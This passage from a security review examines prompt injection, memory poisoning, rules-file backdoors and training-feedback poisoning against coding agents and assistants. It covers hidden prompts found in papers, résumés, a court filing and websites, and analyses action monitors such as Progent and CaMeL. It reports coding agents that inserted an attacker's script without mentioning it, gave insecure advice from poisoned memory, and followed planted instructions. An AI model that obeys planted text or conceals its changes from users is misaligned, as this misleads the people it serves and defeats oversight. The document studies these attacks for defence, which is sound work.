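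The false comment added only two successes, both for SQL injection. For cross-site scripting, the weakness in the badge example, Code Llama left the output unescaped in all ten cases with or without the comment. It also did so in six of the ten cases with sound examples. The model seems to have copied the example code without much regard for the description. A false comment might do more to reassure a stronger model that inspects its examples, or a person deciding what to include in the library, but the experiment tested neither.

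The attack still succeeded on 78 of 85 requests after Gadey and colleagues rephrased them all. It was much less effective when the attacker had not anticipated the task. Among 50 unrelated requests, the search returned a poisoned example for 8, and 6 of those led to vulnerable code.

A defence called CodeGuarder adds advice about likely weaknesses to the model's context. It reduced the attack's successes from 79 to 60 with Code Llama, from 68 to 51 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and from 68 to 34 with Qwen. The search still selected 84 of the 85 poisoned examples in the Code Llama test, so the advice had to counteract bad code that was still in the model's context.

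### Insecure preferences in memory

A poisoned example affects a program only when the search retrieves it, but a preference in an assistant's long-term memory can carry over from one conversation to the next. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies the case of a developer who tells an assistant to remember an insecure shortcut because it makes debugging easier. Weeks later, the assistant may apply the shortcut to production code.

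The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok on 100 Python tasks and 94 tasks in four other languages. For each task, they took a known insecure solution, described its flaw as a preference and asked the assistant to remember that preference. The assistant then wrote three programs in separate sessions, and the researchers ran security tests on each one. Each Python score is the average of three probabilities: that one program fails the tests, that at least one of two fails, and that at least one of three fails.

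| Assistant | No stored preference | Insecure preference stored | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 59.5% | 73.3% | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 74.0% | 11.3 |
| Grok 4.2 | 64.0% | 68.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 61.4% | 64.1% | 2.7 |

Most of the insecurity in the scores of 64 to 74% was there before the assistants stored the preferences, because the Python tasks come from a test suite designed around known weaknesses. The preferences had a larger effect in some other languages, reaching 50.3 points for Qwen in Go. Matching each preference to its task also favoured a large effect, since the assistant had just stored a preference for the exact flaw that the task tends to produce.

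A stored preference was harder to notice than the same words in the current conversation. ChatGPT included a security warning with 27.6% of its vulnerable programs when the preference was in memory and 67.4% when the developer put it in the request. For Gemini, the figures were 15.2% and 57.5%. Both assistants mentioned the preference in over half of their answers when it was in the request. When it was in memory, ChatGPT mentioned it in only 2.3% of answers and Gemini in 10.3%, so a developer who had forgotten the preference would usually get no reminder.

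Chen and colleagues also claim that stored preferences weaken the assistants' warnings, because the warning rate rose by fewer percentage points than the rate of vulnerable code. But the warning rate is calculated only over the vulnerable programs, and it rose slightly, from 22.0 to 27.6% for ChatGPT and from 13.9 to 15.2% for Gemini. The comparison between memory and request is more convincing evidence.

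The preferences were also persistent. Storing a different insecure preference never removed the first one. In ChatGPT, a preference that explicitly contradicted the first replaced it. Gemini kept both, but its code then became about as secure as it had been without the insecure preference. Adding 14 harmless preferences to ChatGPT's memory didn't weaken the effect of the insecure one.

A filter that checked each preference before storage caught every insecure entry the researchers tried, 29 for ChatGPT and 28 for Gemini. These entries openly named the insecure method, so the test doesn't show whether the filter would catch a disguised one. The researchers also tried no harmless preferences, so they didn't measure how often the filter would flag those by mistake.

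The preferences in this study came from the developer rather than an attacker, so the study measures what a bad entry does once it is in memory, but not how an outsider would put it there. One way is an injection like the attack on M365 Copilot that Chang and colleagues discuss. Cisco found another way in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Claude Code keeps notes about a developer's projects in memory files. In the version Cisco's researchers examined, the first 200 lines of these files went into the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. The researchers prepared a project that included a malicious package (packages are ready-made software that other programs use). They asked Claude Code to set up the project, and it offered to install the packages. Once the user approved, a script in the malicious package ran during installation.

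The script overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changed a setting to send the attacker's text with each new request, and it turned the memory feature back on in case the user had disabled it. The researchers then asked the agent where to store an API key, the secret code that a program uses to log in to an online service. The agent recommended putting the key in a source file that the project's other programmers would receive. It advised against the usual safer methods, offered to create the files, and gave no warning.

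The attacker first had to run code on the developer's computer, so text alone wasn't enough. An attacker who can do that could also steal files or change programs directly. Altering the agent's memory also makes the bad advice continue in unrelated projects and appear to come from the agent, which the developer trusts. A filter like the one Chen and colleagues tested wouldn't have helped if it checked only preferences from conversations, because the script wrote straight to the memory files.

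Cisco reports that Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which reduces the memories' authority without removing the memory feature. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including any script that runs under that account, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. Cisco published examples of the agent's answers but no success rates.

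### Rules files with invisible instructions

An attacker may not need to run any code if developers install the malicious instructions themselves. Many teams give their coding agents a rules file, which has the same purpose as the AGENTS.md file in NVIDIA's test. Developers copy these files from one another and from public collections, much as they copy code.

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that the security company Pillar Security named the Rules File Backdoor. The attack uses a shared rules file that looks like a short list of good practices for writing web pages but also contains instructions in invisible Unicode characters. Unicode gives every character a number, and the model receives those numbers even when a person can't see the characters.

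The hidden text directed the agent to add a script from an outside website to each page. According to SC Media, the text presented the script as a security measure required by company policy and told the agent not to mention it to the developer. Karliner then asked Cursor, an AI code editor, for a simple web page. Cursor included the script in the page but did not mention it when describing its work. GitHub Copilot did the same.

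The added script is closer to a backdoor than to an ordinary weakness, because the attacker controls the outside website that hosts it and can change it at any time. Every visitor's browser would then run the new version. Karliner notes that the same method could produce subtler flaws, such as weak encryption or a login check with an exception, but the published demonstration only added a script.

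A poisoned rules file affects every member of the team who uses the agent, and it is usually copied too when someone copies the project to start a new one. Karliner gives no success rate for either product. Pillar Security offers a tool for scanning rules files, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

Both companies initially treated guarding against the attack as the user's responsibility. Cursor's developers maintained that the attack wasn't a vulnerability in their product, and GitHub replied that users must review Copilot's suggestions before accepting them. On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its website displays a warning for any file that contains hidden Unicode text. GitHub advises developers to open such a file in an editor that shows the hidden characters and check whether they are necessary.

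### Attacks on the model itself

Attackers can also get weaknesses into generated code by corrupting the model's training. Munir and colleagues trace this method to *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021), which showed that poisoned training data could corrupt a code-completion system. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons ordinary users have. The attacker gets the model to choose at random between a safe and an insecure answer, then gives a thumbs-up to the insecure one, and the company later trains the model on this feedback. The researchers simulated this on a 7-billion-parameter model with 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. Afterwards, the model disabled certificate checks in 60% of open-ended coding tasks and chose the insecure option in 53% of two-option questions.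 The main text doesn't give comparable rates from before the attack, so it is unknown how much of this the attack caused, and 53% is close to chance. Such an attack could reach every user of the model and leave nothing suspicious in any project, but the attacker has to wait for the next round of training and hope that the company doesn't filter the feedback.

### What scanners and reviewers caught

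Companies commonly run static scanners, programs that look for weaknesses in code without running it. Munir and colleagues checked how many of the vulnerable programs in their attack each type of scanner would have stopped:

| Scanner | Vulnerable programs caught |
|---|---|
| Bandit, which applies fixed rules to Python code | 21.4% |
| Taint analysis, which traces a visitor's input to sensitive operations | 32.1% |
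| Phi-3, a small language model acting as a judge | 71.0% |
| All three together | 78.4% |

The scanners probably performed worse than these figures suggest. They were among the five detectors used to identify the vulnerable programs, so a flaw that all five missed was not counted. When Munir and colleagues excluded each scanner's own results from the labels used to evaluate it, the figures fell only slightly, to 74.5% for all three together. But no human expert had determined which programs were actually flawed.

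The language model did best, but other results suggest caution about relying on one. Gadey and colleagues had two models judge 85 programs that Qwen had written under attack. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found the chosen weakness in all 85, while GLM-5.1 found it in 68. They used GLM-5.1's more cautious verdicts for their main results. The two judges disagreed on 17 programs, far more than the two extra successes from the false comment.

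Security tests caught the flaws in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but the test suites were built for those particular tasks and weaknesses, which a company facing an unknown attack couldn't do. Asking the assistant to consider security risks and write secure code also helped. On tasks where the stored preference had caused the flaw, this request cut the average rate of vulnerable code from 53.4% to 29.0% for ChatGPT and from 53.8% to 20.2% for Gemini. However, ChatGPT's code then passed its functional tests 61.9% of the time, down from 77.8%, sometimes because it had added unwanted restrictions.

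GitHub and Cursor's developers fell back on human review, the protection with the least evidence behind it. None of these experiments gave the corrupted code to working programmers and counted how many noticed the flaw. Munir and colleagues cite controlled studies in which people with AI assistants tended to write less secure code, often without realising it, but these are only indirect evidence about how well people review code.

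Some attacks are easier for a reviewer to see than others. Karliner found that the hidden instructions were also invisible on the page where GitHub users approve proposed changes, so even a careful reader could have missed them and accepted the rules file. GitHub's warning now addresses that problem, but it can't flag a harmful instruction in visible text. The script that Cursor added was visible in the generated page, so a reviewer who read the page could have asked where the script came from. An unescaped name is harder to spot in new code, because the reviewer has to notice that a call to `escape` is missing.

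## Cases found in real documents and on real websites

Researchers planted the text in nearly all the attacks described so far. Since 2025, journalists, court staff and security teams have also found text that other people planted to steer AI systems. They found it in scientific papers, job applications, a lawsuit and ordinary websites. Each find proves that someone attempted an attack, but few of these cases include both things needed to tell whether it worked: the model's output and some idea of what the model would have written without the planted text.

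### Papers that asked for praise

Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it. Many publishers forbid reviewers to use AI, but some reviewers still have a model read the manuscript and draft the review. On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported hidden instructions to such models in 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries (Nair, 2026, *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers*). The papers were preprints, posted on the website arXiv before review. When a reporter selected all the text of one preprint, an extra line appeared on the white background.

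*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten contained a request for a positive review, and three contained a request to recommend acceptance. Others combined the two or listed strengths that the review should emphasise. Seven of the 18 contained identical prompts, probably copied from one another or from a common source.

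Lin rejects the defence that the prompts were traps for reviewers who let a chatbot do their work, because the prompts consistently favoured the authors. They would also have made poor traps. A trap has to produce something that exposes the reviewer, such as an odd phrase that no person would write. A favourable review doesn't show that a reviewer used a chatbot, since an honest reviewer might write one too, and it helps the author even if nobody catches the reviewer.

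*Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a test of one of these prompts, which its authors had printed in white at the end of their paper. The model ignored the prompt's request to leave out any negatives. Its review was positive, but it had also rated the paper very highly without the hidden text, so the prompt may have had no effect.

Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) had much more success with their own hidden instructions. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* reports that ChatGPT followed them in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. The instructions could change a review's tone and its recommendation to accept or reject. Placement may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because instructions near the start of a document consistently had more influence than later ones. Torrielli and colleagues also tried several kinds of injection, and a request for praise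 makes a visible difference only if the model would otherwise have been critical.

These experiments show how a hidden prompt can affect a chatbot's review, but not whether any reviewer gave one of the 18 manuscripts to a chatbot or whether a paper was accepted as a result.

Conference organisers can use the same method for defence. They hide an instruction that makes the model leave a recognisable mark in its review, then search the submitted reviews for that mark. Torrielli and colleagues include this kind of watermarking among the uses their results support.

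### Job applications with invisible skills

Employers who receive thousands of résumés often use software to sort them before a person reads any. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés for hidden text. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and dated from July 2019 to December 2025.

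The detector first used a set of rules to pick out text that a person would struggle to see, such as letters smaller than four points or nearly the same colour as the page. GPT-5 then judged whether each extract was an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident, such as a leftover watermark. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

The researchers estimated from manual checks that 86.1% of the flags were correct, which would reduce the share to about 0.9%. They still treat 1% as a lower bound because the detector may have missed cases. A second method found 41 genuine cases that the first had missed.

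Most of the flagged résumés in Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* contained no hidden instructions, although it describes them as if they did. In one of the two collections of résumés, 90.5% of those flagged hid only data, and in the other 95.7% did. These percentages imply that only about 140 of the 196,682 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a command to the model. The most common addition was a list of skills. Some applicants invented work experience or copied the requirements from the job advertisement.

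The rest are data injections, though many of the applicants probably weren't thinking of language models. In the older collection, 0.6 to 0.8% of résumés already contained hidden text between 2019 and 2023, when most screening software searched for keywords. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Duke University's account describes a quickly accelerating trend, which fits the rise in 2024 but not the later fall. The number of such résumés may still be growing, because hireEZ's total volume has grown.

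It is also unclear how many of the hidden claims were false. An applicant who knows Python might hide the word because a long list of tools doesn't fit on the visible page. A summary that mentions Python would then be accurate, although the recruiter couldn't see where the claim came from.

Zhang and colleagues had no record of who got an interview, and they chose not to test the résumés on working hiring systems. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) recounts an applicant's claim on Reddit that, after months without results, he hid an instruction in his résumé and got an interview within 24 hours. The blog's author doubts that anyone can know whether the hidden text was the reason. The applicant's wording is identical to an example from the hireEZ data, which suggests that job seekers share templates.

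Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of an effect in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They added subtle self-promotion to résumés without adding new qualifications. In controlled experiments, this improved an applicant's ranking when the competing résumés were of similar quality. A small advantage would matter most in such cases in real hiring, but the experiments didn't involve real employers.

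### A motion that asked for agreement

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against New York Bariatric Group filed a motion that contained tiny white text. He had asked for a default, a ruling against a party that fails to respond properly, and the chief clerk had refused. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes the court's finding that the hidden text directed any AI model to agree with the motion and work towards undoing the clerk's refusal.

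Extra white space on the page revealed the hidden text. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed it while reading the documents on paper, but 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits someone working for the court. After the court warned him, the plaintiff continued to hide text in his filings, including jokes and a link to a video.

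The attempt failed because, as Spader wrote, his court doesn't use AI to review filings. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes him as writing that the hidden text "had no impact on a ruling". It might have failed even if the court had used AI. 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT denied it. When the reporters then asked about a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. The denial is better evidence than this explanation, which ChatGPT gave only after the reporters had told it what to look for. However, this was a single trial, and a weak motion could lose on its merits.

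The plaintiff's defence resembled the one for the scientific papers. He said the hidden text was an audit to check whether the court was using AI. But an instruction to agree with the motion is a poor test, because a judge could grant the motion without using AI. Spader didn't find the explanation credible.

On 6 August, Spader withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically and required him to file on paper, but allowed the lawsuit to continue. White text disappears when printed on white paper, so the sanction blocks this trick. The plaintiff pointed out to 404 Media that light grey text might survive printing and become readable again when the court scanned the page.

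Spader relied on the court's general power to protect its own proceedings. A recent Connecticut rule requires people to check AI output before they file it, but it doesn't cover text they plant for someone else's AI tool. Bush and Gray believe this is the first US decision to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a court.

Spader also cited a case from Brazil, where a labour court had sanctioned two lawyers for hiding white text in a petition. The security company JetStream reports that the court used an AI tool to review documents and that the tool detected and blocked the hidden text.

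### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

The papers, résumés and motion could influence only the task in which a model read them. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described how companies also influence later conversations by using "Summarize with AI" buttons, which many websites offer.

Suppose the maker of an accounting package puts such a button on its blog. The method then works as follows:

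1. The button is a link to the website of an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Copilot. The link itself contains a prompt, which the maker has written in advance.
2. A reader clicks the button. The assistant opens with the maker's prompt already in the box where the reader would normally type.
3. The prompt begins with a request to summarise the blog post, which is what the reader expects. It also contains a request to remember the maker as a trusted source on accounting software.
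4. The assistant writes the summary. If its memory feature accepts the second request, it also saves a note about the maker.
5. Weeks later, the reader asks which accounting package to buy. The assistant's software adds the saved note to the context window, and the model treats it as one of the reader's own preferences. The recommendation may then favour the maker.

This text arrives as the user's own message, rather than as a hidden line in a web page, and the saved note then becomes part of the trusted context in every later conversation. A defence that tells the model to distrust web pages wouldn't apply to the message or the note. The user could read the whole prompt by hovering over the button or looking at the assistant's input box, but few people would think to check.

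Microsoft's researchers searched 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses rather than criminals. They worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts that Microsoft printed contained a request to remember the company as an authority or a source to cite. The most aggressive contained a full advertisement for the assistant to store. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised as a way to get a website into an assistant's memory.

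Microsoft demonstrated the first four steps on a made-up website, which then appeared in the assistant's list of saved memories as a trusted source. The evidence for the last step is weaker. In the report's main example, which Microsoft presents as hypothetical, a finance chief spends millions on a supplier that a poisoned assistant recommended. When Chen and colleagues stored insecure coding preferences in assistants' memories, those preferences affected later programs, so a saved preference for a supplier could plausibly affect later advice. Microsoft didn't measure how often this happens.

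The count also covers only prompts in links, and doesn't show how many people clicked them or how many assistants saved the note. Microsoft found that results varied between assistants and changed over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Copilot. Microsoft has some commercial interest in the threat because it sells security products, and the report includes search queries for them.

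### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest search for planted text, which covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, the servers that websites run on. The pages came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Many matches were harmless, because articles and tutorials about prompt injection contain the same phrases. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

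The search found injections on about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000, though Khodayari and colleagues call them widespread. Both figures are lower bounds, because the search would have missed injections in unfamiliar wording, in other languages or in images. It would also have missed almost all data injection, because a false claim about a product need not contain any of the 3,963 phrases it looked for. If websites resemble the hireEZ résumés, in which data injections far outnumbered commands, the search missed the more common kind of planted text.

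Site operators planted 80.6% of the injections themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that platforms publish for others, such as job advertisements, and visitors planted only 1.8%, in comments and similar places. This differs from the usual assumption that an outsider plants the text in someone else's page.

With help from two search engines for internet-connected servers, the researchers found a further 3,312 injections. They then classified all 15,387 by purpose, with some counted under more than one:

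| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, person or website | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

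Most of these operators were apparently trying to keep AI systems away from their sites or spoil what the systems collected. Semantic corruption that benefits whoever planted the text is mainly in the promotion row, which contains about 10% of the injections. That share depends heavily on a few sites, since it includes 542 injections from just two hosts that would make a model cite a particular source.

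About 87% of the injections were invisible to readers, mostly because they were in parts of a page that browsers never display. The injections also tended to stay in place. Of the pages that the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection.

Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different prompts at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the server's full response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. An attack succeeded if the model followed the planted instruction instead of writing the summary. Adding up the results for all the models gives 81 successes in 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

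| Form of the page | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% |
| HTML code | 1.1% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% |
| Full server response | 0.2% |

Small models did worst, following the planted instructions in 8.0% of plain-text runs. The commercial models followed them in 5 of 800 runs and pointed out the injection in about a quarter. In six runs across all the models, the model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway.

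Khodayari and colleagues think plain text is riskier because it removes the clues that a passage was hidden. A model that receives the HTML code can detect that a sentence is in a comment or has a font size of zero. But the rates for the longer forms are low partly because some runs produced no answer. About a fifth of the runs with HTML code and a quarter of those with full responses ended in an error because the input was too long for some of the models.

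The 3.9% for plain text may also underestimate how often instructions succeed when they reach the model. Converting a page to plain text removes the server's headers and HTML comments, both common hiding places for prompts. A prompt in either place never reached the model, so the attack couldn't succeed.

The test is weak evidence about subtler corruption. Nearly all the injections in the collection were attempts to replace the task outright, which developers have trained models to resist, and many would have produced obvious nonsense. A summary that favoured one product but still summarised the page wouldn't clearly count as a successful attack under this measure.

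### A trap that worked

Conference organisers have had the clearest success with injected text outside an experiment. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning used hidden prompts in papers to catch hundreds of reviewers misusing language models. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also had prompts hidden in papers, and several reviewers objected publicly. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on.

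The organisers could detect success unusually well because they controlled the papers and received every review. An author who hides a request for praise sees only the reviews of one paper and can't tell what caused a favourable review. But the organisers' count doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model that ignored the hidden text. Hidden text may also expose the use of a model more easily than it changes the model's assessment of a paper.

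For the other cases, the public evidence shows only attempts. No hiring decisions were reported with the hireEZ résumés, Microsoft counted links rather than altered recommendations, and the Connecticut motion never reached a model at the court. The lack of confirmed successes in these cases is weak evidence that such attempts usually fail, because the people who found them were looking for invisible text or stock phrases and would have missed a false claim in ordinary visible type.

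## Why limits on an agent's actions do not protect its output

Developers can't reliably stop a model from following planted instructions or treating planted claims as true. Many now assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output, and they use ordinary software to limit what the agent can do. These limits are probably the strongest defence available against hijacked actions, but they do much less against semantic corruption, where the agent takes only permitted actions and the damage is in the text it produces.

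### How an action monitor works

An action monitor is software outside the model that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. If the model tries to send an email, the monitor receives the tool's name and arguments, such as the recipient, and runs or blocks the call. Planted text can't override a monitor that applies fixed rules.

Narisetty and colleagues trace this idea to the reference monitor that J. P. Anderson described for the US Air Force in 1972. A reference monitor has to check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify.

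The policy usually follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read messages but not to send or delete them. *Progent* (2025) applies this principle to agents. A language model drafts rules for the user's task and can update them as tool results arrive. Ordinary software enforces the rules.

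Least privilege isn't enough when the task itself requires a powerful tool. An assistant that pays invoices has to be able to make payments, which is exactly what a fraudster wants. Integrity labels address this problem. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, they usually mark data as either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). If the agent produces a value z from inputs x₁, …, xₙ, then

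label(z) = U if any of x₁, …, xₙ is U, and T otherwise.

The monitor blocks a consequential call, such as a payment or a deletion, if the call depends on untrusted data. An account number from a stranger's email is untrusted, so the agent can't send money to it unless the user approves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that tracks labels in this way. On the AgentDojo test suite, FIDES could perform a wide range of tasks securely with a modest loss of usefulness.

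### Planning before reading

Labels are hard to use in practice because once an agent has read a stranger's email, everything it does next may depend on untrusted text, and a strict monitor would block every consequential call. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and calls tools but never sees outside text, which goes to a reading model that can't call tools. The planning model can use "the address found in message 3" in a call without seeing the address, because ordinary software fills it in when the call runs.

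*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this split and five other designs. All six follow the principle that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through outside data |
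| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | The content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Whatever the reading model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside data | The content that the program handles |
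| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Outside data, because this design targets attacks in the user's request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that these designs do not fully protect an agent's output. In one example, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then write to the boss. Planted text in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can change the schedule that the boss receives. In their case study of a mail assistant, they list hiding information from the user as one of the attacker's goals. They also warn that an attacker can still control the output of a reading model that has no tools.

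Map-reduce limits corruption because a malicious document can't affect how the agent treats the other documents. But the fraudster with the false invoice only needs to corrupt the line about that invoice. The action selector keeps planted text out completely because the agent never reads outside data, but this also means the agent can't summarise an inbox.

### Two runs with the same tool calls

Suppose an assistant can only read its user's mail and answer its user. Three messages have arrived, and the third is a fraudster's invoice that gives a new bank account. In run A, the invoice contains no text aimed at the assistant. In run B, it contains planted text that leads the assistant to hide the change of account.

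| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | `list_messages(today)` | `list_messages(today)` |
| Call 2 | `read_message(1)` | `read_message(1)` |
| Call 3 | `read_message(2)` | `read_message(2)` |
| Call 4 | `read_message(3)` | `read_message(3)` |
| Answer about message 3 | The supplier's invoice is due on Friday and gives a new bank account. | The supplier's usual invoice is due on Friday. |

Let C_A and C_B be the two lists of calls, including their arguments, and let M be any monitor that makes its decision from such a list. Since

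C_A = C_B, it follows that M(C_A) = M(C_B).

The monitor must therefore allow both runs or block both, and blocking both would make the assistant useless. Tighter permissions wouldn't help either, because the assistant has only the permissions it needs to summarise the mail.

A developer could treat the final answer as one more action, as Chang and colleagues do in their classification. The two runs would then differ, but the monitor would still need a rule that run B's answer violates. Rules that cap payments or restrict emails to known addresses are easy to write, but a rule for what a faithful summary must mention is not.

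Integrity labels don't distinguish the runs either. Message 3 is untrusted, so both summaries are labeled untrusted, but so is every other summary of that mailbox, including an accurate summary of three newsletters. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that raises an alert when untrusted data reaches a tool call or the final answer. It would raise an alert for every summary of this mailbox, and the owner would probably learn to ignore the alerts. Blocking such answers can also leave tasks unfinished, and CaMeL's strict mode had a low completion rate in Choi and colleagues' tests.

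The harm in run B happens after the assistant has finished, when the owner pays the invoice through the bank's website. No agent calls a payment tool, and the bank receives a genuine instruction from its customer. The labels would have stopped an agent from using the stranger's account number in a payment, but they can't stop the owner from doing so.

### What tests of action monitors count

Researchers usually focus on hijacked actions, which affects how they describe the threat. *SPA* (2026), for example, describes attacks that change which tools an agent calls, pass the attacker's values to sensitive tools, or hide malicious text in a tool's description, but none of these categories covers a false answer to the user.

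Narisetty and colleagues note that checks on actions do nothing against "text-to-text harms", and they expect this gap to grow as people act on more text written by agents. They also report that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such harms from their goals. Narisetty and colleagues' paper isn't peer-reviewed, but they work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools around checks on actions, so they have little commercial reason to exaggerate this weakness.

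They also tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on three parts of AgentDojo. They took eight user tasks from each part, paired each task with all of that part's planted attacks, and ran the whole test three times. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the injected goal.

| Tasks | No monitor | Progent | Progent, with an attack designed against it |
|---|---|---|---|
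| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (mail and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The attack in the last column described the malicious action as a step the user had already approved, in the hope that Progent's rule-writing model would permit it. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that this milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low rate may reflect a weak attack. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it, and it needed about 15 times as many model calls with Progent.

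The 0% for workspace tasks does not show that summaries are safe. Narisetty and colleagues checked one of these tasks, in which the user asked for the number of appointments on 15 May and a summary of each. Text planted in a calendar entry told the agent to forward a security code to an outside address and delete the email that contained it. The agent ignored this and correctly listed three appointments.

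That result shows that a small model didn't carry out two unrelated actions while answering a question. To test the summary, the researchers would have had to plant text designed to change the answer, for instance by making the agent leave out an appointment, and then count wrong answers as successful attacks. They did neither, so their suggestion that small agents tend to resist injection on read-only tasks holds only for injected actions.

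*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) includes a false report among the attacker's goals. It compares several defences on two small open models, using 13 tasks and 156 attacks for each defence and model. The strictest monitor allowed only the calls and arguments that the user's request authorised, and it restricted where confidential data could go. It let through 2 of the 156 attacks with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 with the 7-billion-parameter model.

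All 14 successful attacks were on the same task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report on a pressure reading and the attacker wanted the report to be false. If the researchers divided the attacks evenly among the tasks, each task had 12. The larger model would then have written the false report every time, although the overall success rate was only 7.7%. Aljumaily and colleagues concluded from an earlier simulation that more checking of arguments can't remove this kind of attack.

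They may also understate its importance. Their harm scale depends on the tool used, so writing a file scores 3 out of 10 whatever the file contains. In an industrial plant, a false report that the pressure is normal could be far more serious. The count of false reports may also be too low, because a report counted as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase.

The monitor stopped every attack when the researchers also marked untrusted text and had the same model look for injections. But the attacks used fixed texts and didn't adapt to the detector. With this combination, the smaller model completed 44% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 71% with the monitor alone.

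Chang and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. They took 40 attacks on AgentDojo's workspace tasks that had all failed against it and had another model rewrite them. The new versions stayed on the user's topic, changed only the content of a tool call or answer, and took effect only under a stated condition. Without an added defence, 7 of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded.

MELON, a defence that repeats the run with the user's task hidden and compares the agent's behaviour, let through 8 attacks. This method is poorly suited to an attack that leaves the choice of tools unchanged and may stay inactive when the user's task is missing. CaMeL let through only 1, but the agent completed just 27.5% of its tasks, so it may have avoided some attacks by failing to finish. Two filters that look for injected text let through 3 each. With only 40 cases, the difference between 7 and 8 is not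 meaningful. The test also counted changed tool arguments, so its results don't measure false summaries alone.

### The case for limiting actions anyway

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that the systems are meant only to limit actions, so failing to protect the output doesn't make them defective. Aljumaily and colleagues argue that a monitor's guarantee is valuable because developers can state it as a set of permitted actions, regardless of how the model behaves. In their tests, the rate at which attacks got through differed between the two models, but the same kind of attack got through on both.

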